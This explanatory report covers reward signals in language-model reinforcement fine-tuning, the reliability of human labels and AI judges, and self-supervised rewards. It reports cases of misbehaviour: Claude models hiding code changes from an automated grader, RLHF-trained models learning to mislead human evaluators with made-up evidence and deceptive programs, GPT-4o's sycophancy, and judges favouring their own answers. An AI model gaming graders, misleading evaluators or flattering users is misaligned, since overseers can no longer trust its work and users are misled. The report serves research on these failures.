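# Human and AI-Judge Rewards in Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning: Their Reliability and the Self-Supervised Alternatives

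## What is a reward signal, and who or what supplies it?

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model has already learned to continue text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast amount of writing. Developers now have it answer prompts, attach a number called the reward signal to each answer, and adjust the model so that answers with higher numbers become more likely. The reward signal comes from a grader, which may be a person, a model that imitates people's choices, another language model acting as judge, or a short program that compares the answer with a known solution. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because training changes its rule for producing answers.

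Training increases the reward the grader assigns. It has no access to the true reward, which is the score an answer would get if someone could measure the intended goal without error. When the two differ, the policy can get reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, Anthropic (2026) reports that in some training exercises its Claude models hid code changes from the automated system that graded their work, so that the work would pass.

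### One prompt, four answers

Suppose the policy gets the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" four times. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples from those probabilities, so its answers can differ. If it answers 408, 398, 398 and 418, the grader, a program that compares each answer with the reference answer of 408, gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. A reward based on an automatic check against a known answer or test is called a verifiable reward.

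The update then nudges the model's internal parameters so that the tokens of good answers become more probable and those of bad answers less so. Good and bad are relative to some baseline, and an answer's distance from the baseline is its advantage. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), usually trains a second network to predict the reward the policy should expect, and that network is often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which drops the second network and compares each answer with the others to the same prompt:

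advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the example, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from that mean, is about 0.433. The answer 408 gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. The update makes 408 more likely and the other answers less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a limit, typically about 20%, in one update.

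In the standard version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so a correct answer reached through a faulty step reinforces that step too. *DeepSeekMath* also covers a variant that scores each reasoning step separately. Subtracting the group's average reward creates another problem: if all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *RePO* (2025) links this problem to questions that are too easy or too hard. The training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

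Dividing by the standard deviation matters more for graders that give intermediate scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 produce advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48. A grader that barely distinguishes the answers therefore pushes the policy as hard on that prompt as one that separates them clearly.

DeepSeekMath raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7% by sampling 64 answers per question and scoring them with a learned model. Recent experiments often use only eight answers per question.

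### Learning from people's comparisons

Some requests, such as help with a condolence letter, have no answer key as arithmetic does. For these, developers turned to people, and mostly asked them to compare answers instead of scoring each one separately. The best-known early recipe comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce the training data for a model it named InstructGPT. The contractors first wrote example answers for ordinary supervised training. They then ranked between four and nine sampled answers per prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each comparison is a preference label, a record of which of two answers a person thought better.

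Nobody can rank every answer the policy will ever sample, so the team trained a reward model: a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r, predicting what the labelers would like. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

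If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point gap gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a two-point gap gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the answer the labeler chose. The penalty is 0.13 if that probability was 88% and 2.13 if it was 12%, so confident mistakes lead to the largest corrections.

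Only gaps count in this formula. Adding ten points to every answer changes nothing, and Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point by hand, shifting the scores until the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also assumes that each answer has one underlying quality and that labelers scatter randomly around it. That is a substantive assumption. If half the labelers want a short reply and half want a long one, the two replies end up with equal scores, and nothing in the reward model records that there were two camps. (The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.)

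The reward model then graded the policy's answers to another 31,000 prompts without human input. The training worked well by the team's chosen measure, since labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times its size. The paper describes these as the preferences of a specific group of contractors and researchers.

A reward model has seen only certain kinds of answers, though, and its scores become guesswork on unfamiliar ones. Pushed hard enough, the policy will find odd answers that happen to score well. The standard defence is the KL penalty, which charges the policy for drifting away from the model it started as:

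reward used = r(answer) − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

That logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. At β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.23 points. The original version of GRPO uses the same idea but puts the penalty in the training objective rather than in the reward.

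Developers no longer agree on whether to keep the KL penalty. The experiments in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) use a coefficient of 0.1, while *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the penalty to encourage exploration. Omitting it is easier to defend when the grader is an answer key, which leaves less guesswork to exploit. But the health-question training in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also ran with no effective KL penalty, even though its grader was a language model.

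### AI judges, references and rubrics

An AI judge is a language model that has been prompted or trained to score another model's answers. It can replace the person either by producing the preference labels that a reward model learns from or by scoring each sampled answer directly, without a reward model.

The meaning of a judge's score depends heavily on what the judge is given. With a reference answer, its task is close to matching, such as deciding whether "four hundred and eight" means the same as 408. If it sees only the prompt and the answer being scored, it must also decide what standard of quality to apply.

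A rubric, which falls between these, is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, and the judge scores the answer on each. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which concerns models that write research reports, the judge gives each criterion a whole number from 0 to 4, a program rescales it to between 0 and 1, and the reward is the weighted average. For example, if three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a report scores 4, 2 and 0 on them, the reward is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6, or about 0.67. The researchers then add smaller rewards for format, citations and tool use. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* instead uses yes-or-no verdicts on answers to health questions. Its rubrics include negative weights, so an answer loses points for harmful or incorrect content.

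Scoring with a rubric takes a lot of computing. Eight sampled answers and a twelve-item rubric require 96 verdicts for a single prompt. *PaperGym* (2026) identifies two bottlenecks in rubric rewards, the repeated judge calls and the policy's ability to exploit the judge's blind spots. A rubric also reduces the role of opinion without removing it, because a person or a model chose the criteria and the judge still decides whether a given paragraph "explains the risks clearly".

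### Answers that come with the data

Self-supervised learning gets its correct answers from the unlabelled data itself. For example, a program can hide "harbour" in a book's sentence "The ferry leaves the harbour at noon" and have a model fill the gap. Nobody has to label anything, because the book supplies the missing word. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned largely from masked words like this one. Similarly, a program can rotate a photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and have a model identify the angle. Random guessing is right one time in four. Doing better requires some grasp of how trees, faces and buildings normally stand, which is what the exercise is meant to teach.

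A self-supervised task is made from unlabelled data by changing or hiding part of it, so the correct answer is known without anyone labelling it. Ordinary next-word training fits this definition. A self-supervised reward rewards the policy for solving such a task, which is checked by comparing the policy's answer with the record of what was hidden or changed.

A self-supervised reward can check answers against an exact record and still train the policy on a poor task. "The ferry leaves the dock at noon" is a good sentence, but a strict check would mark it wrong if it differs from the recorded sentence. A photograph of a round plate taken from above has no correct orientation, so the policy cannot tell how far it has been rotated. Even a perfect answer about an angle does not show whether the policy writes kind letters or gives honest medical advice. The case for these rewards therefore rests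 on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks other than the one used in training.

### Where the truth comes from

Graders differ in cost, speed and flexibility, but to judge their reliability, it is most useful to know what a high reward is evidence of.

| Source of truth | Typical grader | What a high reward establishes |
|---|---|---|
| A person's opinion | A labeler comparing answers | This person preferred the answer |
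| A model's opinion | An AI judge, with or without a rubric | The judge's verdict was favourable |
| A known answer | A program with a reference answer, software tests or a proof checker | The answer matched the key or passed the check |
| The data itself | A check against the hidden word or the applied rotation | The policy recovered what the program hid or changed |
| The model's own agreement | A majority vote over the policy's samples | Most samples gave this answer |

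A reward model belongs partly in each of the top two rows, because its score is a model's prediction of people's opinions. An AI judge with a reference answer is also a mix, combining a known answer with a model's opinion about whether the response matches it.

In the bottom row, where there is no answer key, a program can take the policy's most common answer as correct and reward every sample that agrees with it. Among the four earlier answers to 17 × 24, the most common is 398, so the rewards become 0, 1, 1 and 0. The group mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives 408 an advantage of −1 and each 398 an advantage of +1. The samples and the formula are the same as before, but the policy now learns the wrong product. Majority voting helps only where the policy's most common answer already tends to be right.

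*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts rewards differently, by how much human work training continues to need. It puts answer keys that experts write question by question on the lowest level, alongside preference labels, because every new question needs another entry. Reward models and AI judges come next, since they reuse human criteria across many answers. This scheme is a fair reminder that a "known answer" usually comes from a person. It is less helpful for judging reliability, because the next level includes both majority votes and the results of running code, which fail in quite different ways. Running code tests an answer against something outside the policy, while a majority vote uses no outside evidence.

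### What developers use in 2026

*PaperGym* describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, such as checks against a known answer, as the leading approach to this stage of training for reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its model family, describes combining such rewards with a model's judgments. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with GRPO, using simple rules and software tests wherever a task was easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaced the conventional reward model, which returns a single number, with a language model that evaluated answers using rubrics. That judge is the policy itself, which DeepSeek trained to judge and answer together. DeepSeek credits this arrangement with robust scoring from only a small, varied set of human annotations. However, a policy and a judge with the same parameters may share the same misconceptions.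 DeepSeek then merged more than ten specialists into the final model by training it to match their outputs.

Human opinion is still used, though it now often enters earlier, as written principles. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's method, in which Claude critiques and revises its own answers against a written "constitution" during training, so that the company does not rely solely on human feedback. OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning and lists material from users and human trainers among the training data for GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

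Rewards from the data itself and from the model's agreement with itself are confined to research experiments. Yang and colleagues catalogue many agreement-based rewards, including variants that reward the policy's confidence. Their closest examples of data-based rewards include a method that rewards a story plan when it makes the book's real next chapter easier to predict, and another that hides part of a problem and rewards answers from which a model can reconstruct the hidden part.

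## How reliable are human preference labels?

The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT in 2022 agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked between two answers at random. How reliable their labels were depends on why they disagreed the rest of the time and whether they were right when they agreed.

Labelers sometimes make mistakes, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button. Sometimes they have no settled preference, and their verdict depends on the wording or the moment. Two labelers may also disagree because they want different things from an answer, even though each reports their own preference correctly. A whole group of labelers can also consistently prefer the same answer and be wrong about it, which raises the agreement rate.

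| Problem | If the same person judges again | If more people vote |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The second verdict is usually right | The errors mostly cancel |
| Unstable preference | The verdict may change | The vote averages passing reactions |
| Real disagreement | Each person repeats their own verdict | The larger group wins |
| Consistent error | The same wrong verdict returns | The wrong verdict looks more certain |

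### What 73% agreement can mean

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that each labeler finds it with probability p, and that labelers err independently. Two labelers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

The solution is p ≈ 0.84, so each labeler is right about 84% of the time. Both are right in 70% of comparisons and both are wrong in just under 3%. On these assumptions, more labels would eliminate most of the errors, since a majority of three labelers would be right 93% of the time and a majority of five 97%.

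Labelers' errors are probably not independent, because people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one comparison in five contains a wrong answer so plausible that every labeler picks it. Labelers then agree on all of those comparisons, so an overall agreement rate of 73% means they agree on about 66% of the rest. That makes them right about 78% of the time on the rest, but only 63% of the time overall. Adding labelers would not correct the errors on comparisons that mislead everyone.

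The assumption that each comparison has a single right answer is just as doubtful. If labelers were unanimous on 46% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 54%, they would also agree 73% of the time, without anyone making a mistake. Labelers who shared firm views on 46% of comparisons and guessed on the rest would agree equally often. The agreement rate can't distinguish these cases, so researchers need to ask the same person twice or compare the labels with an answer key.

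### Asking the same person twice

Survey researchers found unstable preferences long before AI developers did. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some policy questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at a later date. Many of them apparently had no opinion but answered anyway.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for the InstructGPT recipe. They used two public datasets in which the same person rated several similar prompts. In PRISM, 1,500 people in 75 countries scored chatbot answers. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They counted a contradiction whenever one person's scores on two similar prompts differed by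 at least 15 points.

In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were contradictions, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median annotator's contradiction rate was higher, at 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The two PRISM figures are compatible only if the less consistent half of the annotators supplied at most about 35% of the pairs. Many individual rates therefore probably rest on very few pairs, so the overall 20% is a better guide to how often a repeated judgment changes.

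The PluriHarms figure also needs correcting, because only three of its seven prompt pairs meant the same thing. In the other four, which supply 392 of the 673 observations, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so an annotator could be right to score them 15 points apart. On the equivalent pairs, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

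In 44 of the PRISM contradictions, the same person gave different scores to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. The gaps averaged 35 points. One annotator scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as cases like this, where nobody could plausibly hold a preference. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people form on the spot. For example, one annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive. Four more looked like confusion or careless reading. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations. Because the team selected the 44 cases for their large gaps, they can't show how often people score identical answers differently.

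These scores also differ from the comparisons that train most reward models. Someone who uses a 100-point scale inconsistently may still reliably pick the better of two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, particularly those with a clear difference in quality, probably reflect stable preferences. They worry about value-laden judgments, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

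In harm ratings, at least, annotators' contradictions did not average out. The more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent ones, and dropping the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The scale itself could explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room for a 15-point contradiction. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether dropping inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not avoid it by selecting annotators for those traits.

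### What do noise estimates measure?

Most preference datasets contain no repeated questions, so researchers estimate their error rates indirectly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets. The estimates were 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer, 6.1% for UltraFeedback, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP.

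Human labeling probably doesn't vary this much in quality, and the method may explain the differences. The team used Cleanlab, an open-source tool for flagging labels that strongly conflict with a trained classifier's predictions. The noise estimate is the share of labels flagged. A flagged label is surprising given the other labels, but it isn't necessarily wrong. If every labeler always chose the longer answer, a classifier could learn the habit and the estimated noise would be close to zero. Sincere differences in taste, however, would produce a high estimate.

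GPT-4 supplied the scores in UltraFeedback, so the dataset's 6% estimate means that GPT-4's scores were predictable, but not necessarily good. PKU-SafeRLHF, which has the lowest estimate, also includes labels from a language model, alongside human ones.

The two high estimates may have an even simpler cause in how the data were converted. Pan and colleagues use reward models that learn from one answer and one label at a time. For the three low-noise datasets, they turned graded scores into yes-or-no labels. HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons, and the paper does not explain how the team converted them. If each answer was simply labeled "chosen" or "rejected", the classifier had to predict whether an answer had won without seeing the one it was compared with. Since a good answer can lose to a better one, an estimate close to 50% might then mean mainly that the classifier was close to guessing.

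The range from under 2% to nearly 48% suggests that "label noise" means different things in different datasets, so it is weak evidence of how often people are wrong.

### When labelers agree on the wrong answer

Careful, consistent labelers can still be wrong because of what they believe about the model's abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. A labeler who assumes that the car will drive perfectly prefers the short road. If the trained car drives imperfectly, it goes over the edge by following that preference. In a human study, changing what people believed about the agent's abilities shifted their preferences.

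The more common worry is that labelers cannot see the error at all. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when training rewards answers for looking right to people. They used two tasks with known answers so that they could count the evaluators' mistakes. In the reading task, QuALITY, the policy got a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers and argued for it. In the programming task, APPS, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

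The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they used two versions of the reward, one from a reward model trained on people's evaluations of arguments about such passages and the other from a model trained on general chatbot comparisons. For programming, they had no large set of human judgments. Evaluators in a pilot study mostly wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the team set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise. This stand-in correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

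Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but correctness barely changed.

The clearest damage was a rise in the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

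| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers had changed, and the evaluators had not become lazier. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the policy often made up irrelevant evidence, or started defending one option and ended up defending the other. After training, it made up more convincing evidence and argued consistently. Its wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the tests the students wrote. One of them passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, whereas the program it wrote for the same problem before training passed 58% of the full set but failed the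 evaluator's first test.

As a control, the team trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness went up, and the false positive rate rose much less than when the reward imitated human approval. On the reading task, many evaluators marked themselves unsure, since this reward did not train the policy to argue well. These results suggest that the harm came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

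In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned how natural the experiment was. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task scored arguments about a story without seeing the story. The policy saw only about the first 482 tokens, and in the critics' check, GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. Since the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, the policy had little to learn except how to sound convincing. When the critics ran the original code, the policy ended up giving the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

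They then reran the version with the general reward model, but gave the full passage to both policy and grader, switched to a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and prompts but went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen's team replied that they withheld the passage deliberately, because real evaluators often lack time to check a long source. That fairly describes many labeling jobs, but the 2024 paper does not mention the choice and presents its set-up as standard practice. The critique is also incomplete, since it covers one of the three set-ups and does not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that roughly 30% of problem descriptions were cut short, but they did not retrain the policy on the full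 descriptions.

I would keep the result, but I would not assume the effect is the same size in commercial training. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to get careful people to accept wrong answers when its grader lacks the evidence to tell right from wrong, and the rerun shows that giving the grader that evidence can remove much of the problem.

### The thumbs-up button

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

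OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

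OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users' verdict. Testing with more users would probably not have helped. The users accurately reported that they liked the answers, but OpenAI had treated this as a sign that the answers were good for them.

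### Weighting labelers by reliability

One way to handle unreliable labels is to estimate how much to trust each labeler. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference, which can be answer A, answer B or a tie. The method starts with a guess at the true preferences and estimates how often each labeler reports them correctly. It then uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

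The method then gives contested comparisons less influence on training. With five equally reliable labelers, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of about 0.88 and a 3–2 vote about 0.51. The method also drops comparisons it infers to be ties. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, the share of ties was 12% under ordinary voting and 29% under this method.

The gains were uneven when Huang and colleagues tested the weights with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the weights raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%. Simply removing the comparisons that annotators were least sure about raised it to 45.2%. With the weights, a Qwen model's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Some of the largest gains came with another training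 method that had performed very badly on the unweighted labels.

This method works well for slips and can limit the influence of people who answer almost at random, but it helps much less with the other problems. If most labelers fall for a persuasive wrong answer, the method treats that answer as the true preference and rates the few who saw through it as less reliable. A minority with consistent but different tastes also looks unreliable. Pan and colleagues' remedy, which drops labels that conflict with those on similar answers, has the same weakness. They tested it by flipping labels at set rates, which simulates slips fairly well but shared mistakes poorly.

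### Treating disagreement as information

Other researchers object to the idea of a hidden true preference. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the question of when Malaysia became independent as an example. Malaya became independent in 1957, while Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. Either year can be a reasonable answer, and a reward that favors only the more popular one teaches the policy to ignore the other.

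Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts about local and often value-laden matters. Three participants saw each prompt and marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more participants.

Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The number of such prompts therefore can't show that the approvals reflect distinct cultural viewpoints. The evidence for that comes from the reasons participants wrote down. The number does show how many acceptable answers a single-winner rule discards. But people can find two answers acceptable and still think one is better, so the result does not make every ranking arbitrary.

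A developer who keeps the disagreement must still decide whether the policy should present several views, adapt to each user or follow a majority. Adapting to users makes sense only if their preferences are stable enough to learn. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some apparent conflicts of values come from vague instructions. If one labeler takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, the developer should rewrite the question before modeling them as two groups with different values.

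They propose repeating a small share of questions, some verbatim and some reworded, and varying the order of the answers. This would help a developer distinguish one labeler who keeps changing their mind from two labelers who consistently disagree. It would not identify labelers who are consistently wrong, because that requires a reference answer.

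## How reliable are AI judges?

An AI judge is easier to test than a person because researchers can have it repeat the same comparison thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. The basic test for either is to collect answers of known quality, get a verdict on each and count how many verdicts match the known labels. The meaning of that count depends on where the labels came from.

### Accuracy on benchmarks

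*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with experts' preferences. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is plausible but wrong. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a good answer and a worse one. A judge that guessed between two answers would be right about half the time.

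| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 84.8% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 83.6% | 81.2% | 94.0% |
| GPT-oss 120B (2025) | 83.3% | 85.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83.2% | 66.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B (2025) | 81.0% | 64.5% | 82.9% |

GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4o by nearly 15 points on JudgeBench but by less than half a point on MT-Bench, probably because people disagree about preferences, so even a much better judge can't match all of their labels. Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these judges may do better in normal use.

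Percentages like these flatter a judge, because guessing already earns some matches. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. When two verdicts are equally common, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues report kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench. By this arithmetic, chance doesn't account for the whole gap between their percentage agreement and their kappas, although they attribute all of it to chance. Part of the gap probably comes from how judges handle ties, because the percentages leave out comparisons that people called ties, while the kappas appear to include them. On RewardBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro has 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.90, about what the formula predicts.

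Newer benchmarks are harder. In RewardBench 2, a judge mostly has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25%. On this benchmark, *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 84.1% for a conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters and 85.0% for its own method, which gives a 27-billion-parameter judge a packaged evaluation procedure. Such scores predict training results imperfectly. According to *UXBench Pro* (2026), the earlier benchmark RMB showed only a weak correlation between accuracy on pairs of answers and how well the resulting models were aligned.

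Average accuracy also hides poor performance on ambiguous items. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges deciding whether answers were accurate were right about 96–97% of the time overall, but only 62–66% of the time on the ambiguous items. Moving from the shortest prompt to the longest barely changed overall accuracy, but it reduced the share of mistakes that were too lenient from 81% to 52%. That is a large change for a reward signal, because lenient mistakes reward wrong answers and strict ones punish right answers. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) reports the two error rates separately for this reason.

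When no answer is objectively better, judges differ mostly in their priorities. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 judges compared about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 8–11 over two home-workout plans, although all 19 found the same plan more specific. However, judges who picked different winners agreed only 64% of the time on which answer was more factually accurate. *JudgeProfile* also estimated how much weight each judge gave each attribute, and found that Google's Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

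### Order, length and style

To test for order effects, researchers show a judge the same two answers twice and swap which comes first. A judge with no order bias would pick each position half the time. In Norman and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 came within half a percentage point of 50%, while GPT-5.4 picked one position 58% of the time and Qwen 3 8B 69%. The median judge changed its verdict after a swap on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs.

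Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal order bias. Qwen 3 8B had the worst order bias of the 21 judges but almost perfect repeatability (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect), because it kept choosing the answer in the same position. Judging each pair in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties removes most of the bias but doubles the number of judgments. Scoring one answer at a time avoids it entirely.

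Studies disagree on how strongly AI judges' verdicts are associated with answer length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between two answers (below 0.011 for every judge). In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. They found a large association, with a doubling of an answer's length linked to a rank 1.31 places better.

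Neither study isolates the effect of length. Longer medical answers may be more complete, and completeness was one of the five criteria Ansari and colleagues gave the judges. Their paper describes a cleaner test by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, who paired long answers with unrelated medical questions and found that some judges still scored the answers highly.

Style is easier to separate from substance. RM-Bench, as *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes it, has three good and three bad answers to each of 1,327 prompts, with varying length and formatting. In the hardest comparisons, the wrong answer is more polished. According to *FastGuide* (2026), the bad answers contain small but decisive errors. In the results that *Skill-RM* collects, the 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 92.8% and an older 70-billion-parameter model scored 75.4%, so a larger model is not necessarily better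 at ignoring style.

On realistic tasks, flawed work can look good in more ways. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming. The program never released the memory it used and would eventually crash, and a human expert gave it 1. The judge also praised another program's error handling as "defensive", although the code silently discarded every error. The judge had identified the relevant code but misjudged its value, so telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

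### Preference for its own answers

A judge that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. Ansari and colleagues distinguished these explanations by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. If a model ranks its own answer second and the other seven judges rank it fourth on average, its self-preference is two places.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, even though the prompt didn't identify who had written what. This bias was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for the smaller of two Qwen models. It was about the same when the judges had no scoring criteria, and slightly smaller when they saw the models' names.

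Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which ranking was right in any one case. But the models can't all have ranked their own answers correctly, because on average they placed them above 65% of the competing answers. In any single ranking of eight answers, an answer places above 50% of the others on average.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on tasks where their verdicts could be checked automatically. In one, judges had to say whether a program would pass each of a set of software tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failing program of its own as one by an unrelated model. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 made few mistakes on other models' programs. On a second task, which involved following instructions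 such as "no commas", only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically significant preference for their own output.

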